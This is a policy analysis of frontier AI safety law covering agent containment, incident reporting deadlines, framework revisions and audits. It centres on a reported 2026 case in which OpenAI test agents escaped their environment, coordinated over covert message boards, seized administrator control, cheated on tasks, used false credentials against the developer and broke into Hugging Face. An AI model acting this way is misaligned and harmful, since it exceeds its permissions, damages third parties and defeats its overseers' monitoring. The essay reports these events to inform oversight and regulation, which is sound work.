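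Outside testers pose a similar difficulty because they often need the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. A developer can give them that version through a monitored interface, with individual accounts that expire when the work ends. The developer should not cite security to withhold access that the tests require.

### Keeping agents inside their test environments

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The RAND levels deal with the theft of weights, so they do not measure protection against such break-ins. A company could fully protect its weights from theft and still give an agent a route to the internet.

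Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares such an incident to a plane on a test flight falling on people who were not passengers. The people at risk have not agreed to the test and may not know it is happening.

Isolated networks, narrow permissions and detailed logs help with both problems. But an agent starts inside the environment, often with its safeguards deliberately switched off, and needs tools to do its work, so the developer should treat it as an untrusted insider. Before a test, someone other than the team running it should confirm that the agent has no unnecessary connections or working passwords for real systems. During the test, staff need an alarm for activity outside the permitted area and a way to stop every copy of the agent at once.

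These checks must also cover partners. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three of its incidents to a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Because the test involved a live connection, the testers needed to limit what the model could do online rather than isolate it.

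The laws cover the containment of agents during testing only indirectly. In California, it fits best under the duty to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, since the duty to describe security practices concerns the model weights. The EU Code lists sandboxes, which isolate the code that a model runs, but mainly to stop a model from copying out its own weights. A clearer rule would require developers to contain any agent they test without its usual safeguards, and to check the containment before the test begins.

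### What to publish

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The EU Code also lets signatories leave sensitive details out of their public summaries, but the AI Office receives fuller information.

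Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a network map or a list of unrepaired flaws would help an attacker, and most readers would learn little from it. But a developer can use the same exception to hide poor security, and the public cannot judge whether a redaction is justified without seeing the redacted text.

Companies could safely publish more than they usually do, including which attackers they expect to stop, which models that claim covers, who checked it and when, and whether they have granted any exceptions. Anthropic's admission about state hackers shows that a company can disclose an important weakness without explaining how to exploit it. The details should go to a regulator or auditor with the expertise to check them and strong enough security to protect them, since a collection of several companies' security plans would itself be a target for theft.

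### The cost of the highest levels

RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would severely reduce productivity. Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow research. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

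In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible with the technology then available, and said that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Governments can learn what foreign intelligence services are planning and vet staff in ways that companies cannot easily match. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. The work would have to start early, because new buildings and secure hardware take years. State help could give the government more influence over a company, which is a concern after the dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration.

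Anthropic has launched "moonshot" research projects on security, but it has not promised to reach SL4 unilaterally. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, argues that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A requirement would at least spread the cost across competitors. Demanding SL5 now would be unreasonable, but a legislature could require companies to plan for it so that their new data centres do not rule it out.

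These measures can't protect a model once its developer has published the weights. The EU Code therefore ends its security duties at publication, and exempts models less capable than one anyone can already download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, defended open weights in July, arguing partly that people who protect systems from attack need capable models too. Hugging Face used open models to investigate the July break-in after safeguards on closed models blocked the work.

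A developer that plans to publish its model's weights still needs to secure them until then. Its tests may show that the model is too dangerous to release, and it can keep the weights private only if nobody has already taken a copy.

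## Reporting and responding to incidents

Tests and security measures sometimes fail, so a developer has to decide before release what its staff will do if a model causes harm or escapes the company's control. Staff will need to detect, classify, contain and report the event, and to investigate its cause and correct the fault. Events that a developer must report are "critical safety incidents" under American state laws and "serious incidents" in the EU.

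### A procedure to have ready

The state laws leave most of the procedure to the company's own framework.

The EU Code sets more detailed requirements, starting with how companies detect incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must check sources beyond their own monitoring, such as media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also give users, other developers and third parties a clear way to report problems, which matters because the victim of an attack may notice it first.

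Staff then have to classify the event. An engineer on night duty is poorly placed to work out what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means, so the company should write down examples in advance and name someone to decide doubtful cases.

Containment can involve stopping the model, cutting its network connections and changing passwords, while keeping the logs. The person on duty needs the authority to take these steps without waiting for a manager, even if that interrupts an expensive training run. No state law prescribes them. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York requires developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

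A first report to a state can be very short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. The developer may amend the report when it learns more but does not have to. None of the three state laws expressly requires the developer to explain the cause. A signatory to the EU Code must report the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action. It must also update the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

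Much of this information disappears quickly. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission therefore considers it essential that companies keep records continuously, before anything goes wrong.

### Definitions and deadlines

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. It is any of the following:

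- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk (unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour)

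The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets a deadline of 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for reporting an incident, depending on the type of harm.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
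| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
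| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | As above |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | As above | As above |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | As above | As above |

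The EU gives developers longer to report a death than a cyberattack, so its deadlines do not depend only on the severity of the harm. This makes some sense, because an attack may still be spreading and officials can warn other possible victims. Signatories also cannot wait for proof that a model caused the harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the Code covers disruption of critical infrastructure that a model is reasonably suspected of having caused.

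The Illinois statute, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The National Law Review gives the same figure, but some other secondary sources give 15 days. The section on incidents has no delayed start, so this duty begins when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A short deadline achieves little if the developer controls when it begins. In California, a company that investigates slowly could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the investigation ended. New York tries to prevent this by also starting the deadline at a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, but the New York State Senate's text joins this to the developer's formal determination with "or". A developer could claim that it may count from the determination, which will normally come later. Illinois avoids that argument by using only the reasonable belief.

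None of the three laws specifies whose knowledge of an incident starts the reporting period. An engineer may have seen the important facts weeks before anyone told the company's lawyers. A statute could settle this by starting the period when any employee responsible for safety or security learns those facts.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach shows how long information can take to reach the people who need it. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

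The trouble had begun in May, during training. The timeline below comes from that account and from OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another messages on an internal service and reached the internet without permission | One team saw instances of both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the internal service | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cyber test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
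| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover, shut the service down and told its maker about the flaw. Leaders of the response did not understand the significance of the messages |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI had not yet detected the attack |
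| 16 July | Continued probing OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the attack, but OpenAI had not connected it to its agents |
| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. It made the connection and told Hugging Face on 20 July, then told the public on 21 July |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged messages, about 700 of which joined the attack.

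Eight days passed between the first compromise of Hugging Face's systems and the alarm that led OpenAI to investigate. Even then, OpenAI did not realize what its agents had done until it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. On 27 June, an alarm worked and staff traced the activity to the right test, so better detection alone would not have been enough. The people deciding whether to stop the run also needed to know what another team had seen a month earlier.

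OpenAI paused some training, quarantined the internal model's weights, and isolated its tests more tightly. It also devoted more computing power to monitoring the models' written reasoning and is centralizing its incident response.

The investigation found causes beyond weak security. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, so they kept looking for increasingly risky ways to pass. Many had already obtained the right answer by cheating but wrongly believed the scoring system would reject it. Fixing the software flaws would not remove the motive to cheat, so a company investigating such an event should examine its network and also the tasks and rewards it gave the model.

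OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the agents' behaviour independently. The groups published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, or the discovery on 19 July. The best evidence on how staff responded therefore comes from OpenAI itself. A regulator that orders an outside review after a serious incident should set the review's dates and scope.

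### Which laws would have required a report

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. It covers unreleased models. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model probably met the law's computation threshold. It is harder to determine whether the event met the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

OpenAI lost control of the agents, but its account describes no deaths or injuries, so the definition's clauses on loss of control and access to weights don't apply. It also describes nothing close to California's minimum for a catastrophic risk.

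The clause on deception provides the best argument for a report. The agents used false credentials against OpenAI's own systems, which arguably deceived the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI could reply that this happened during an evaluation designed to elicit hacking. But the evaluation was meant to measure attacks on the software in its tasks, not on OpenAI, and some of the earlier misconduct took place in training. The state would also have to show that the behaviour was evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's description of the breach as a "warning shot" for the world would support that claim.

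California's law therefore probably did not require a report, though a cautious lawyer would have advised sending one. If a report was required and the reporting period began on 20 July, it was due by 4 August. If the alarm on 27 June counted as the discovery, the report was due by 12 July, while the attack was still under way.

The EU Code fits the event better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches without requiring injuries. OpenAI had signed the Code and would have had until 25 July to report if the reporting period began when it connected its models to the breach. The duty may not cover the internal model, since OpenAI never put it on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach gives the AI Office a stronger claim to a report if OpenAI had already supplied that model in the EU. The Commission could not yet have enforced the duty because its enforcement powers began on 2 August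 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

| Rule | Would it have required a report? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | No injury or catastrophic damage; the deception clause is arguable |
| New York and Illinois, if already in force | Probably not | Nearly the same definition as California's |
| New York's RAISE Act before its 2026 amendments, if in force | Probably yes | It covered models that acted without a user's request |
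| EU Code | Probably yes for GPT-5.6 Sol, if on the EU market; doubtful for the internal model | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if enacted | Probably not | The breach involved an unreleased model and began in a structured test |

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July came within all of these deadlines if they ran from 20 July. But a public statement is not necessarily a report to the right agency, and the next company may not disclose an incident publicly.

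### Drafting around the last accident

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. The bill would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

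The bill would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to third parties, but the model mainly responsible was for internal use only. A covered incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this breach began during a test.

The revenue condition creates another gap. An operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If each new model counts as a new system, no model will meet this condition when it is released, however dangerous it is. A drafter could avoid this by counting the whole company's revenue, as the state laws do.

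The testing exemption has a sensible purpose, since a developer that had to report every success by its red team would either flood the department with reports or test less. However, the draft mistakenly exempts events based on where they started. The exemption should cover what happens inside the test environment and end when the model reaches a system that the testers had no permission to use. A developer would then have to report a model that broke into Hugging Face, but not one that broke into a practice network.

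Lawmakers could check for such gaps by applying a draft definition to several past incidents before they vote. Applying it to the Hugging Face case would quickly have exposed the problem with unreleased models. They could test other parts of the wording against a theft of weights, a near miss and an incident involving a released model.

### Late reports and victims abroad

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September.

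The delay between June and August was in detecting the access, and a reporting deadline would have done little to shorten it. The delay after that was 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI learned of the access. Even 10 days would have exceeded a 72-hour deadline or the EU's five-day deadline for a serious cyber breach. OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline only if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

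The state laws would probably not have helped Australia. If the access caused no injury or catastrophic damage, it would fall outside most of their definition of an incident. A report would also have gone to an American state agency. California's law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's law refers to "other governmental entities", which might include them.

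None of the three state laws specifically requires the developer to tell the victim. A separate duty to do so would be useful, and it should apply whether or not the event meets the definition of a catastrophe. The owner of a system can change passwords and check for missing data as soon as it knows about a break-in. A legislature could require the developer to notify the owner, wherever the owner is, within 24 hours of identifying it, and to send a copy to the national cybersecurity agency if the system belongs to a foreign government.

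Early notices will sometimes be wrong, which is a reason to let a developer send a preliminary notice and correct it later. A mistaken warning usually does the owner less harm than weeks of not knowing about an incident.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. OpenAI had one on 5 July, when its responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. No outside company had yet suffered a serious break-in. A 72-hour reporting rule would have required OpenAI to report this by 8 July, three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face.

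The report would more likely have helped inside OpenAI than through an official, who might not have read or understood it in time. Writing it would have forced someone at OpenAI to explain what the agents were doing, and that person might then have found the team that had seen the messages in May.

California's legislators chose a narrower approach, limiting some categories of critical safety incident to those "that actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the legislature describes incident reporting as a way to learn about emerging risks and respond when dangerous capabilities appear. The narrower definition fits poorly with that purpose, because reports that are mostly filed after someone has been hurt will often provide this information too late.

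New York also narrowed its definition of a reportable incident. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier definition that covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorized access to its weights. The amended law counts such access only if it results in death or injury. If spies stole a dangerous model's weights but had not yet used them, the theft would probably not count.

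California's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident slightly more broadly. FindLaw's copy also counts unauthorized access to model weights that results in property damage or loss. A theft of weights that cost a company $10 million but injured nobody could therefore be a critical safety incident under the part of SB 53 that protects employees, but not under the part that requires the company to report. This looks more like a drafting oversight than a deliberate policy.

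Companies have reasonable objections to reporting near misses. The term is hard to define, and a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more near misses than one that hardly looks. If reporting many of them damages a company's reputation, a reporting requirement may reward poor monitoring.

Under the EU Code, a signatory that reports a serious incident must also report related patterns from its monitoring, which may include data on near misses. This requirement applies only after a serious incident has occurred, so the data comes too late to help prevent that incident.

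A better rule would list a few events that a developer must report even if nobody suffers harm. Good candidates are unauthorized access to the weights of a model that has crossed a capability threshold, a model entering an outside system without the owner's permission, and a model taking over the systems meant to contain or monitor it. The last of these would have covered the events of early July. Developers could report less serious attempts as totals in the summaries of internal risk they already send to the states.

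### Sorting the reports

Without such a division, an agency could easily receive more reports than it can read. Suppose five developers each run a million agent tasks a day, and an agent tries to get around a control in one task out of every 10,000. If each attempt required a report, the agency would receive 500 a day. Reading them at half an hour each would take 250 hours a day, or more than 30 full-time staff. If one attempt in 1,000 reached an outside system and only those required individual reports, the agency would receive one every two days.

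Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make early, and they expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public, which gives it a basic order of priority. A sensible next step would be to ask everyone who reports an incident whether it is still going on, whether it has spread to other systems and whether the model's weights are secure. Officials could then pick out urgent cases without first understanding how the model works.

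Reports from the public will vary more in quality, but the office should not leave them all until last. Hugging Face knew about the July attack before OpenAI did, and a report from such a victim could be the first useful warning. The form could let an organization whose systems are under attack identify itself, so that the office reads its report first.

There is little evidence yet of how well any of this works. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has a portal for developers and the public but gives no figures on the reports received. The office's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027. New York's follows a year later, and Illinois has until 1 January 2029.

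### Confidentiality and who should receive reports

New York and Illinois, like California, exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank and keeps details of unrepaired flaws away from attackers. But it can also lead other developers to repeat a mistake that one company has already reported.

The annual summaries are meant to share lessons without naming companies, but so few developers have models this large that readers may guess who was involved. For example, readers would immediately recognize OpenAI in an account of an attack on another AI company in July 2026, even if the account left out its name. If officials remove enough detail to prevent this, readers may learn very little. Officials could instead publish a short technical warning as soon as the affected companies have fixed the flaw, and name the developer unless there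 is a security reason not to.

Companies will also worry that a report could become evidence against them. According to act legal, the European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. American aviation offers stronger reassurance for near misses. Pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator.

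AI laws could use the same approach for near misses that a developer reports promptly and honestly. That approach would be too generous for serious incidents, where the public needs to know whether the company broke its own rules. Illinois sends every incident report to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. New York sends reports to the office in its financial regulator, and that office only has to consider passing them on. New York's arrangement is probably better for learning about near misses, while Illinois's makes it harder for officials to overlook a violation.

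The ideal agency to receive incident reports would have technical staff, secure systems and someone on duty at night. Emergency agencies are used to responding at all hours but may know little about AI models. New York's financial regulator has useful experience because it already receives reports of cyber incidents from banks and insurers within 72 hours. However, the agents in the Hugging Face case behaved in ways that an ordinary cybersecurity team would not expect. Whichever agency a legislature chooses should have an agreement with experts who can examine the model's logs on the day a report arrives.

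## Auditing compliance, tracking revisions and penalising breaches

Suppose a developer's framework promises eight weeks of outside testing before each release. In May, the developer releases a model after six weeks of testing. In June, it rewrites the framework to promise only four. An auditor who checks the May release in December against the framework on the company's website will conclude that the developer did more than it had to. The auditor needs the version that applied in May to find the breach.

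Developers often revise their frameworks and do not always explain what they changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how many changes a reader could identify from a developer's account of a revision, such as a changelog or an announcement.

### Changes that developers do not announce

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers and traced 710 commitments. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how firmly the developer promises it, what the developer discloses, or what the developer must do in response to a result.

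Zhu classified each material change by what someone who read only the developer's account would learn. A change is "announced" if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is "partly announced" if the account names the commitment or its group without giving the direction or substance of the change. It is "silent" if the account does not identify the change.

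Suppose a revision makes ten material changes, and the developer announces four, partly announces three and leaves out three. A strict standard counts the partly announced changes as unidentified, and a lenient standard does not:

strict rate = (3 + 3) / 10 = 60%

lenient rate = 3 / 10 = 30%

The real figures are close to these. In the eight revisions that came with an account, readers could not identify 252 of 392 material changes (64%) under the strict standard and 118 (30%) under the lenient one.

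| Revision | Material changes | Unidentified, strict | Unidentified, lenient | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
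| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

The other four pairs came from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as unidentified would raise the overall rates to 71% and 43%. The totals also leave out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit. Including those would lower the rates.

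Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 new commitments also count as changes. A new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one, but the 75% figure alone can't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. It also counts trivial and important changes equally.

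Some of the unannounced changes were clearly important. Anthropic replaced a promise to pause with a promise to act promptly to reduce the risk, but did not mention this in its account of the framework's second version. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access", but kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. It did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it had replaced a threshold that gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as its example with one that referred only to "historical rates".

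Under the strict standard, readers could not identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore seem to describe weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, but are not much more likely to omit them.

One author designed the study and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass and ran the reliability checks, so a product of one company under study helped to judge all of them. The models mostly agreed on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment. They agreed less on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly, which makes the lenient rate the more reliable of the two. The rates also depend on the unit of counting, because a one-sentence summary of a whole section can omit many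 commitments at once. When Zhu counted by section, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

### A duty to list every change

California requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its safety framework, and Illinois will do the same. Under the EU Code, a signatory must review its framework at least every twelve months, keep a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

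Zhu argues that a very general statement can satisfy these duties. For example, a developer could say that it had made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive but not say which ones it had dropped. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. There are too few revisions to judge the law's effect, especially as the later group includes companies that SB 53 may not cover, such as Naver. But there is no sign in these figures that having to justify changes has made the changes easier to find.

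Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework, in a form readers can check against the text. The developer in the opening example would write that it had cut outside testing from eight weeks to four, and that this weakened the framework. A marked-up copy also shows the change, but readers have to pick it out from the corrected dates and tidied sentences. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework, it marked up 15 passages, nine of which contained the five material changes. Its written summaries fully identified only three of the five.

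The extra work would be modest. The largest revision in the study had 86 material changes, and its writers should know what they changed. A more serious problem is that developers may dispute what counts as material, or call a weaker promise a clarification. A legislature could limit this by requiring developers to show the old and new wording side by side, and by applying the ban on false statements to the list of changes.

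Two more rules would help auditors. A weaker commitment should take effect only once the developer has published it, which would remove the doubt about which version applies during California's 30 days. Developers should also keep every dated version online. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced at the same address, or under the same version label, without a new identifier, and two of the replacements made material changes. The changelog in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the document that counts under SB 53, describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from its site, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

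### How an audit would run

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. A company that qualifies as large after that date has 90 days before the duty begins.

In the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the audit covers the act's section on frameworks, which also deals with transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and false statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor has to check them only where the developer's framework makes promises about them. An auditor would sensibly start by listing the framework's commitments and the dates on which each applied.

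The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of anything it has published, but it can restrict note-taking and copying and insist that auditors read documents on its premises. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor without notes may be unable to defend a critical finding a year later. The auditor could instead keep notes that the developer cannot edit, on a secure system at the developer's offices.

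For each commitment, the auditor would look for records that staff made at the time, such as test logs, minutes and access lists. A memo written just before the audit is much weaker evidence. There will often be too many records to read, so the auditor should choose a sample without the developer's help. Suppose staff approved 200 exceptions to a security rule in a year and 10 of them broke the framework. An auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 34% chance of missing all 10. With a sample of 60, the chance falls below 3%.

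The auditor then writes an opinion on whether the developer "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviations, explain them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The act does not define "substantially" or "material", so one auditor might treat six weeks of testing instead of eight as a serious breach and another as a minor delay. Listing every deviation, however small, would let readers judge for themselves.

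Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can request access to the report, but the act still allows redactions, so they would apparently need a subpoena or some other power to read the rest. This limit is strange, because officials are best placed to act on a finding that the company considers too sensitive to publish. A legislature should require the developer to give them the full report.

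The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor hired promptly would have very little conduct to examine. The first informative reports may not appear until 2029.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia says lawmakers there are considering how to prevent this conflict of interest (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

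A state could avoid much of the problem by collecting the fee and assigning the auditor itself. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its law, and could collect audit fees in the same way. The developer would lose control over who saw its secrets, so it should be able to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest or poor security.

Two California bills took other approaches. As drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them, but it would not have required frontier developers to hire an auditor. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify models, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. This protection would give developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but also an incentive to look for the most lenient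 certifier.

California's SB 53 left out the compulsory audits that SB 1047 had included, but Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted that they could come back under the state's next governor, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports.

The companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 have accepted outside auditors in principle. AP describes the accord as focused largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Voluntary audits can give auditors useful practice before 2028, but a company can end one when it starts to produce uncomfortable findings, which are the findings outsiders most need.

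Finding qualified people may be harder than paying them. Illinois requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. If each annual audit took eight people three months, auditing five developers would take only about ten person-years of work a year. But many of the best-qualified people have worked for the developers and may still own shares in them. Others earn money by testing models before release, and would be checking their own work if they audited the same company. Mondaq advises developers to start identifying qualified evaluators now.

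State officials also need expertise to understand the audit reports. California's attorney general announced in early 2026 that he would build his office's own knowledge of AI through a new oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

### Keeping to a framework and being safe

The Illinois act requires only an audit of compliance, not the broader examination of "model risks and mitigations" that Mondaq describes.

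When an alarm sounded on 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated it but let the test continue. Two weeks later, the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the framework committed staff only to investigating such alarms, an auditor would have found that OpenAI had complied.

Auditing each company against its own commitments could also make a careful company look worse than a competitor that made none, because only the careful company can be found in breach.

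Auditing both companies against a common standard would reduce this problem. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. This would help most with matters auditors already understand, such as access controls and record-keeping. It would help less with determining whether a model is deceiving its testers, because auditors have no settled method for doing so. Nat Purser, of an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

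The requirement to assess internal controls lets Illinois auditors go somewhat further. An auditor could report that the safety officer had never delayed a release, or that the team monitoring alarms couldn't stop a test. A legislature could also require a short list of the major risks that the framework does not address. The auditor would not have to decide how serious those risks were, and readers would be less likely to mistake full compliance for safety.

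### Employees who report breaches

Because an auditor visits once a year and sees only a sample of the records, employees who see the work every day may be the only people who know that a test result disappeared from the final report.

Illinois protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the emergency management agency, the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report. A developer can't punish an employee for making such a report or use a contract to prevent one.

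Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who reports one. Directors and officers see the reports at least quarterly, except any report that accuses them of wrongdoing.

The definition could leave out people who learn something important by chance. For example, an engineer who maintains a message service might notice that test agents are using it to communicate, but might have no formal responsibility for safety incidents. That engineer would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A better definition would cover anyone who works on a frontier model or the systems around it, including contractors.

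Enforcement is weak as well. The Illinois act gives no private right to sue over violations and sets no civil penalty for retaliation, so an employee fired for reporting a breach would again have to use the older law. Whistleblowers in California are in a stronger position because SB 53 gives them a private right of action (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

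### False and misleading statements

California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

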